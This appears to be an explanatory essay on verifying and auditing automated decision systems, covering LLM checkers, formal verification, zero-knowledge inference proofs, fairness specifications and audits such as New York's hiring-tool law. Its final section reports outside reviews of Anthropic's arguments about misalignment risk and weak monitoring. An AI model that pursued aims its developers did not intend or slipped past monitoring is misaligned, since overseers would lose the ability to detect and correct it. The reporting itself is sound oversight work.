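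The worst case for the insurer is a checker that repeats the mistakes its system makes with confidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied a similar case, comparing two classifiers, which return only probabilities, with three language models that reason before answering. Despite this difference in design, the two kinds of model often made the same errors. On one classifier's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

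Checkers are still useful despite these results, because disagreement between them can help reviewers find errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts examined 100 statements that an automated checker had accepted and found five wrong. Among accepted statements that a second model disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of those chosen at random. The 27.3% figure is based on very few errors, but it suggests that handlers should start with the files on which checkers disagree.

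A checker may also do better in the insurer's case than in these experiments. The insurer's model learned from past claims that included hardly any of the rare kind, while a language model can compare a claim with the policy's wording without having seen a similar one. Whether that is enough to catch the 200 is hard to test. The insurer can plant known errors among the files and measure how many a checker flags. But it can't plant errors of a kind that nobody has noticed, so even a measured detection rate of 99% might not apply to the 200.

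## What can be proved about a learned model for all inputs?

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Because that range includes rare inputs, the proof rules out even violations of a kind nobody has noticed, which a test, a handler or a second model could miss. If the insurer could prove that its model never refuses a valid claim, nobody would need to know which rare claims to check. Programs now produce thousands of proofs about neural networks, but the properties they prove are much narrower than that.

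### A proof by cases

Suppose a tiny network calculates a payment y from two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The insurer wants to be certain that the payment is never negative. Testing a million pairs of numbers wouldn't prove this, because infinitely many other pairs would remain untested.

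The quickest method is to track ranges. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves that range unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU narrows that range to between 0 and 1. The payment therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These interval bounds are correct but too loose to be useful. A payment of −1, for example, would require the first term to be 0 while the second is 1. This is impossible, because the first is 0 only if both inputs are 0, and the second is 1 only if x₁ is 1.

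Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU changes nothing, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is never negative.
- If x₁ is below x₂, the second ReLU gives 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is never negative either.

Every pair of inputs falls under one of the two cases, so the proof is complete.

The first ReLU didn't need a split, because its input is never negative. But each unit whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases. Ten such units can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

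Verification programs avoid most of these cases by using better bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using that line for the second term gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2

This bound is closer to the true minimum of 0 than −1 was, and computing it required no splitting. A program using this method computes such a bound first. Only if the bound doesn't settle the question does the program split the problem and compute new bounds for each part.

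No known method can verify every network quickly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this is because logic puzzles can be encoded as networks, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also quickly solve a huge class of puzzles for which nobody has found a fast general method. This is a worst-case result, and many networks are much easier to verify.

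### What the tools can prove now

Katz and colleagues tried their program on 45 prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. One property they tried to prove was that a network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a certain limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The program proved this for 41 of the networks in about 110 hours in total and ran out of time on the other four.

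These networks are now an easy test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 questions about them, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The competition's main track had 3,373 questions, and a program could settle each with either a proof or a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A selection shows what it could and couldn't do:

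| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice meets a stated condition throughout a region | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the class | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
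| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | The same, for changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same, for changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

A model's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove things about it. The transformers were harder than a network almost 2,000 times as large, partly because transformers multiply and exponentiate quantities, and the results are difficult to bound with straight lines. The proofs also differ in how large a range of inputs they must cover.

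The programs make mistakes too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about transformers, but that result deserves some suspicion. ACT made ten errors elsewhere, and the designers of the transformer questions had removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples, which could have exposed a false proof. An auditor could rely more on a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

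Many verification methods assume that a network calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. A proved property may therefore fail for an input very close to the decision threshold, where rounding can change the outcome.

These tools could already be useful for the insurer's conventional scoring model. An engineer could check whether the system pays a given combination of policy, damage and paperwork for every amount from 100 to 5,000 and every age of policy. The program would return either a proof that it does or an example of a claim the system refuses. This is better than testing one artificial claim per combination because it also covers untested amounts and policy ages. A handler would still have to judge whether the refusal was wrong.

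Most competition questions concern robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged. A robust model can still give wrong answers, since a model that refused every claim would be perfectly robust.

Proofs that cover all inputs are mostly infeasible for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of only ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier with only black-box access may have to query all of them in the worst case, so a practical proof needs a set of inputs with a structure that the verifier can exploit. Results for language models are still modest. The largest example in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) is a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers replaced some of the model's parts with short programs, then verified one small circuit,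 which closes quotation marks, on 1,280 listed prompts.

### Guarantees that rest on samples

Randomised smoothing offers a weaker guarantee for networks that are too large to verify directly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to turn any classifier into a new one with a provable safety margin. The new classifier makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the old classifier on them and returns the most common answer.

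Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. If p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every input within the distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The guarantee holds because moving the input a little also moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the most common answer keeps its majority.

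On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled 49% of images correctly and was certified to keep those labels under any change smaller than 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could stay within this limit by changing one value by almost half its range, or by changing all 150,528 values of a typical image by about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

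Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit. If all n copies get the same answer, the formula for error-free audit samples applies here too. With 95% confidence, p is at least 0.05^(1/n). For σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
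| 100 | 97.05% | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 1.72 |
| 100,000 | 99.997% | 2.01 |

The radius thus depends on how much computation is used. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), tight certificates typically take 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model per input. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

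Cohen and colleagues' theorem is exact, but each certificate also relies on a sample that may be misleading. If the insurer certified a million decisions at 95% confidence, up to 50,000 certificates could be wrong on average. At 99.9% confidence, up to 1,000 could still be wrong on average.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the insurer would have to use that version for real decisions. Adding noise makes sense for photographs but makes less sense for a field that records whether a receipt exists. A wrongful refusal can have a large certified radius, which would only mean that the system also refuses many similar claims.

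### Proving which model made a decision

An ombudsman who investigates one refusal may have the simpler question of whether it came from the model the auditor tested. A vendor can save money by secretly running a smaller model, as Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *zkGPT*. Even an honest vendor may not want to reveal its parameters to prove which model it ran. A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it.

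The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. For each claim, it supplies the model's output and a proof that parameters matching the fingerprint produce this output from this input. The ombudsman's software checks the proof against the published fingerprint. In *NanoZK* (2026), the vendor also commits to the values passed from each layer to the next and proves each layer's computation separately, so many computers can work on the proofs at once.

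A calculation can sometimes be checked without repeating it. Much of a neural network's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. To check a claimed result C, an auditor can pick a random column of numbers r and compare C × r with A × (B × r). This takes only three million multiplications, and if C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate checks and also hide the numbers.

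A proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that producing a proof for 16 tokens of text, using 32 processor threads, took 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 16 to 131 seconds for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, but these times cover only the operations that its proof includes. These figures come from different set-ups, so they don't show which system is fastest.

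At 388 seconds per claim, proving all of the insurer's million decisions would take one such machine about 12 years, so 13 machines could keep up. That is affordable, and the vendor could reduce the cost by committing to every decision and proving only those that the ombudsman later picks at random. Proofs would cost more for many of today's leading language models, which are much larger than Llama-2-7B, and should cost far less for a conventional scoring model.

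*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a faster method. The vendor commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a path through the network. This makes the proof larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and discloses the parameters on the path. A single check covers only part of the calculation, so it should give weaker assurance than a proof of the whole.

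A full proof establishes that the committed model ran correctly on a particular input. If the auditor tested the same committed parameters, the vendor can't have used a different model for that decision. Unless someone extends the proof to cover those steps, it doesn't establish that the input matched the claimant's documents or that the insurer's own software applied the right threshold. Above all, it doesn't establish that the decision was right, so the vendor could supply valid proofs for all 200 wrongful refusals.

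### What exactly should someone prove?

Every proof needs a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers can get the specification wrong even for a narrow task. One of Katz and colleagues' properties was that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The verification program correctly found violations in 35 networks, but the engineers then decided this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advice.

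"Never refuse because of age" is harder still, because one can make it exact in several ways:

- The model doesn't receive the claimant's age.
- Changing the age and nothing else never changes the decision.
- The system pays the same share of claims from older and younger people.
- The system pays the same share of valid claims from both groups, and the same share of invalid ones.

A model can satisfy a rule against receiving a person's age and still infer it from other details, such as how long the person has held a policy. Testing whether the output changes when only the age changes doesn't detect this. The test can also require the system to give sensible answers about impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 40 years of driving experience.

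The rules about shares can contradict each other. Suppose 90% of older people's claims are valid, but only 80% of younger people's. Let t be the share of valid claims that the system pays, and f the share of invalid ones, with both the same for each group. The system then pays 0.9t + 0.1f of older people's claims and 0.8t + 0.2f of younger people's. The gap is

(0.9t + 0.1f) − (0.8t + 0.2f) = 0.1 × (t − f)

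This is zero only if t equals f, meaning the system pays invalid claims as readily as valid ones. Any system that does better must break one of the two rules. No proof can establish which rule the insurer should follow, so that decision belongs to legislators, courts and managers.

The rules also require different kinds of evidence. A verifier can check whether changing the age changes the model's output by comparing two copies of the model that receive the same claim with different ages. Katz and colleagues could do these proofs only for small networks, because the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs. The competition's old format couldn't express properties that involve several runs of a network, but a version released in 2026 can. The rules about shares depend on the mix of claims that people actually file, so no proof about the model alone can show that it meets them, and someone has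 to count or sample real decisions.

Even a test that changes only the claimant's age is hard to define when the input is free text. A claimant's letter may mention a pension or grandchildren, and it is unclear which words a fair test should change. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes formal fairness certificates for language models, partly because replacing a word with a synonym can change a model's prediction. Such a certificate can cover a set of substitutions, but someone must first decide which substitutions to include.

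The sentence classifiers in the competition have a related problem. The verifier works with 30 numbers that represent each sentence, and the property covers a box that contains the numbers for all of that sentence's generated paraphrases. Some points in the box may not match any sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

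The insurer most needs the rule "refuse only unjustified claims", but nobody can state it as a formula over raw documents. Two claimants could submit identical photographs and invoices, one after a storm and the other after damaging the roof on purpose, and no formula that uses only the documents could tell the justified claim from the unjustified one. Even where the documents do contain the answer, a formula that correctly identified every unjustified claim would itself be a complete claims system, so the insurer could use it instead of the model.

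### Will AI-written proofs help?

In 2026, AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures and wrote the proofs in a form that a computer can check line by line. AI is also reducing the work needed to verify neural networks. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to create a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, ahead of programs that researchers had developed over many years. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions and gave no wrong answers.

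These advances help most where people already agree on what to prove, as with the famous conjectures, which mathematicians had stated precisely long before anyone proved them. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but not that a definition of "unjustified" matches the commitment in a policy. Some networks may also have no short proof, however capable the AI searching for one.

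AI could still help people write specifications. A language model could propose five exact versions of the rule about age, and a verifier could search for claims on which they disagree. A manager may find it easier to decide ten of these claims than to choose between formulas. This would expose ambiguities earlier, but someone with the authority to settle them would still have to do so. That person would probably never see a claim of the rare kind unless one version happened to treat it differently from the others.

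### The case for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) argues for much wider use of proofs. Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and the paper argues that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. It concludes that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. The proposal combines a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to that model.

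The argument for proof is strongest for intolerable failures that are too rare to rule out by testing, such as those Butler and Finelli considered in aircraft software. A proof doesn't require years of failure-free operation.

Critics object that such a proof is only as reliable as its world model. Engineers can describe the geometry of two aircraft quite well, but a model of everything that an AI system might do to people and institutions would be enormous and certainly incomplete. Supporters can reply that a guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and that a cautious world model can allow for what its designers don't know. That works for uncertainties the designers have thought of, but they may miss others. An insurer's world model would have to describe how storms, builders and fraudsters produce claims, and it could easily omit the rare kind of claim for the same reason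 that the training data did.

Developers can also design a system to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network for classifying small photographs that was trained to resist changes to its inputs. It classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that tiny changes would not alter its answer for 66%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of such images correctly. Losing that much accuracy might be worthwhile in a system that can kill people, but it would lead an insurer to wrongly refuse many more than 200 claims.

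### Verified rules around an unverified model

A cheaper compromise is to leave the model unverified and prove something about the ordinary software around it. Suppose the insurer's software applies these rules in order:

1. If the policy is active, a receipt is on file and the amount is at most 500, pay the claim.
2. Otherwise, if the model recommends payment, pay up to the policy limit.
3. Otherwise, send the claim to a handler.

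None of the rules ends in a refusal, so the software can never refuse a claim by itself. This proof takes only one sentence because it holds whatever the model recommends. It remains valid if the vendor retrains or replaces the model, as long as nobody changes the rules. Engineers can enforce other simple limits in the same way, such as a ban on payments to closed accounts.

The rules cost money. Under the first, the insurer will pay some small fraudulent claims that the model would have caught. It will also need about 30 full-time handlers to read the claims that the model would have refused. The insurer could raise the limit of 500 to reduce their workload, but it would then pay more fraudulent claims.

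The proof also covers only the fields that the software reads. If a neural network determines from the scanned documents whether a receipt is on file, the rule applies to the network's output, which may be wrong. The insurer's 200 claims are among the most likely to be misread because their paperwork is unusual. If they were misread, most would go to a handler instead of being refused automatically, and the claimants would be paid only if the handler recognised that the claims were valid.

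## What have audits of systems in use found and missed?

An auditor of a system in use doesn't know beforehand how many errors the system makes, and usually has to ask somebody for the data. Published audits are also unrepresentative, because a company that pays for an audit can often keep it private. Even so, outsiders have found serious faults in systems that organisations had used for years, and some of those faults were common.

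### Two hospital algorithms and a welfare model

American health systems use software to choose patients for extra help, such as a nurse who coordinates their care. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained the inputs, scores and medical records of nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The software predicted the cost of a patient's care about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill white patients, so the software gave them lower scores.

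An auditor who checked the model only against its developer's target would have passed it. The researchers found the fault because they also checked it against patients' illness, which they had the records to measure. The manufacturer then confirmed the result on 3.7 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer together tested a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

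Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a vendor's claim more directly in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they tested, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays, and about 88% of those alarms were false. It still missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

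Epic objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. A better threshold would trade misses against false alarms but would not change the AUC. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The researchers didn't need the model's parameters to evaluate it, because the hospital already had the scores and the outcomes.

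*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for picking welfare applications to investigate. Before using it, the city consulted experts, chose a readable type of model and withheld nationality and gender from it. Tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged too many applicants who weren't Dutch, so the developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women too often instead. It was also no better than the caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

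The city gave the journalists versions of the model and data on real applicants, which let them check its account. The tests before launch seem to have been honest and competent, but they didn't predict how the model would treat new applicants. The city learned that only by running a pilot it was prepared to end.

### What New York requires of hiring tools

In these three cases, someone chose to audit the system. New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial decision systems. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days beforehand. Enforcement began in July 2023.

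The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it, though other discrimination laws still apply.

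In the city's worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, and their ratio is 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, to avoid such unstable figures. This is statistically sound, but the smallest groups may never appear in an audit.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people. A tool that picked candidates by lottery would have ratios close to 1. This kind of audit would also miss the invented insurer's fault. If all 200 wrongful refusals fell on one group of 50,000 claimants, the system would pay 89.6% of that group's claims instead of 90%, for a ratio of about 0.996.

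Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same software can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

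Soon after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The searches and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The data don't show that about 95% of employers broke the law. An employer for which no audit was found may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may have hidden the report too well for a student to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. An auditor of the insurer would face the same problem if the insurer could decide which claims went on the list.

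The reports the students found had favorable results, with nearly all of their 386 impact ratios above 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. The law gives employers a reason not to publish, because its fines for one violation a day can't exceed about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that cites the published ratios could cost more.

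Selective publication can make audited tools look much better than they are. Suppose 60 of 100 audited tools have a ratio below 0.8. If employers publish all the good results but only one in six of the bad ones, the public sees 40 good audits and 10 bad ones. The share of bad results then appears to be 20% instead of 60%.

Results looked worse in a larger collection. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the smaller collection's results less than it seems to, because an audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8.

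The underlying data were often poor. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing, and a few audits lacked this information for most applicants. If a tool selected s of the a applicants known to belong to a group, and x others are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in the range

s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

Suppose 500 of a group's 1,000 known applicants were selected, and there are another 500 applicants whose group is unknown. The group's selection rate could be anything from 33% to 67%. If the most selected group's rate is 50%, the impact ratio is between 0.67 and 1.33, so nobody can tell whether it meets the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 in this worst case, though they consider it unlikely that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. If the unknown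 applicants resemble the known ones, the figure is 28%.

Employers may also pool their data with data from other companies that use the same tool, which made it hard to tell whether an audit described the employer that posted it. An auditor with too little real data may use test data instead, and 16% of the reports were based on test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit did not test the tool's own scores.

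### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the department's head at the time told the city council that the department had received few complaints. She also acknowledged that it was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law.

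In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm conducts audits under the law, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the findings is similar.

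The test calls are a good example of testing a control directly. They showed that complaints could easily get lost, so the small number of complaints did not necessarily mean that most employers complied. The review of the 32 companies is weaker evidence about employers in general because it covered only companies that had published audits.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up ways of finding violations without them. Its approach may be changing. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission.

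Other lawmakers may not think they need better audits. Connecticut's new law borrows from New York's but requires notices to candidates instead of bias audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law takes effect in October 2027, and Connecticut courts may still consider an employer's bias testing.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

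Local Law 144 bars auditors who helped build or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems might not get next year's contract.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes to see what AI audits could learn from them. They define a first-party audit as one a company conducts of its own products, a second-party audit as one conducted by a customer or its contractor, and a third-party audit as one conducted by an ostensibly independent body. They warn that these labels can mislead, since a consultant paid by the company may also call the work a third-party audit. They prefer to ask how the system chooses audit targets and scope, how independent the auditors are, what access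 and legal protection they get, what professional standards they must follow, and what has to happen after the audit.

New York's law specifies the calculation in detail but most other parts of the audit only loosely. Cen and Alur point out that it lets auditors decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. It also lets them exclude some periods of past data if they disclose this. Employers usually rent the tool from a vendor, so the employer's auditor may be unable to examine the model or the training data.

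The best evidence that an auditor's source of payment matters comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Measuring emissions is also easier than judging a hiring tool, but a client's influence should, if anything, be greater where the auditor has more discretion.

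Financial auditors also take money from the companies they audit. After the Enron scandal, American law tried to limit this conflict of interest. A committee of the board now hires the auditor, the auditor may not sell the company certain other services, and the PCAOB inspects the audit work. A listed company can't withhold its audit report because it dislikes the result. Even so, PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in roughly 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, though they pick many of the riskier ones. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI, with mandatory audits by professionals who follow set standards under government oversight. New York requires audits but has hardly any of this oversight. Nobody routinely inspects the auditors' work, and researchers had to discover the random scores themselves.

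### The charge of audit-washing

The German Marshall Fund uses the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that let a company claim credit without doing the work. Some of its evidence comes from the outside assessments of companies' privacy programmes that the Federal Trade Commission often requires when it settles a case. These assessments measure a company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance during a period when courts had ruled against the company in several cases.

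Several of the New York audits also fit this description. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor's published audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group, although the vendor wrote that the audit had ensured its features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor said tools had "passed" even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

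A rigorous audit can also fail to bring about change. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The 89-page final report, published in 2020, called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The auditors were independent enough to embarrass their client, but nothing obliged Facebook to adopt their proposals. It promised to adopt more of them, but not all.

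Defenders of imperfect audits can reasonably reply that Gerchick and colleagues could expose the missing data and the random scores only because a law had forced employers to publish something. Before 2023 there was usually nothing to criticise. The German Marshall Fund itself supports audits and wants clearer rules about who conducts them, what they cover and which standards apply. But this defence works only if audits contain enough detail for critics to check. An audit that consists only of a certificate lacks that detail, and may persuade a regulator that the matter is closed.

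### How the failures came to light

Routine random sampling doesn't seem to have uncovered any of the best-known failures. Obermeyer's and Wong's teams each used complete records from a single hospital, including what later happened to the patients. Amsterdam's staff found the problem in their own pilot. In New York, researchers and state auditors read what employers had published.

The people a system fails are sometimes the first to notice. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that face-detection software didn't register her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru later tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender, in *Gender Shades* (2018). With only black-box access, they tested the systems on 1,270 photographs they had assembled with a balanced mix of skin types and sexes. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned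 women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-recognition systems for years without measuring differences in accuracy between demographic groups, as Raji and colleagues point out. When it measured them in 2019, it found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The earlier tests had enough data to check for this, but nobody had divided the results by group.

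People harmed by a decision can report a problem only if they know that something went wrong. A patient whom the sepsis model missed did not know it existed, and a rejected job applicant rarely knows how a tool scored other people. Insiders know more but may be unable to speak. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed researchers who had criticised large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its own staff's warnings about bias and misinformation.

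Random sampling would have worked in several of these cases. Thirty sepsis patients drawn at random would have included about 20 whom Epic's model missed, so hospitals could have discovered the problem with a small check against outcomes. A sample that small would probably miss the insurer's fault, which occurs in one decision in 5,000. None of these audits found a failure anywhere near that rare, perhaps only because none of them could have detected one.

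### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders check the claim that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The evaluators have no record of past catastrophes to sample, so they mostly judge whether the company's evidence supports its argument.

In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by three members of METR, assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment here means that models might pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was correct, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm, a reason that becomes weaker with each more capable model. They had less faith in the company's safeguards and training, and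 called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. That version still showed more than the public one, and examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

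METR has disagreed with Anthropic more openly on other points. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. METR examined the August version of that argument in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

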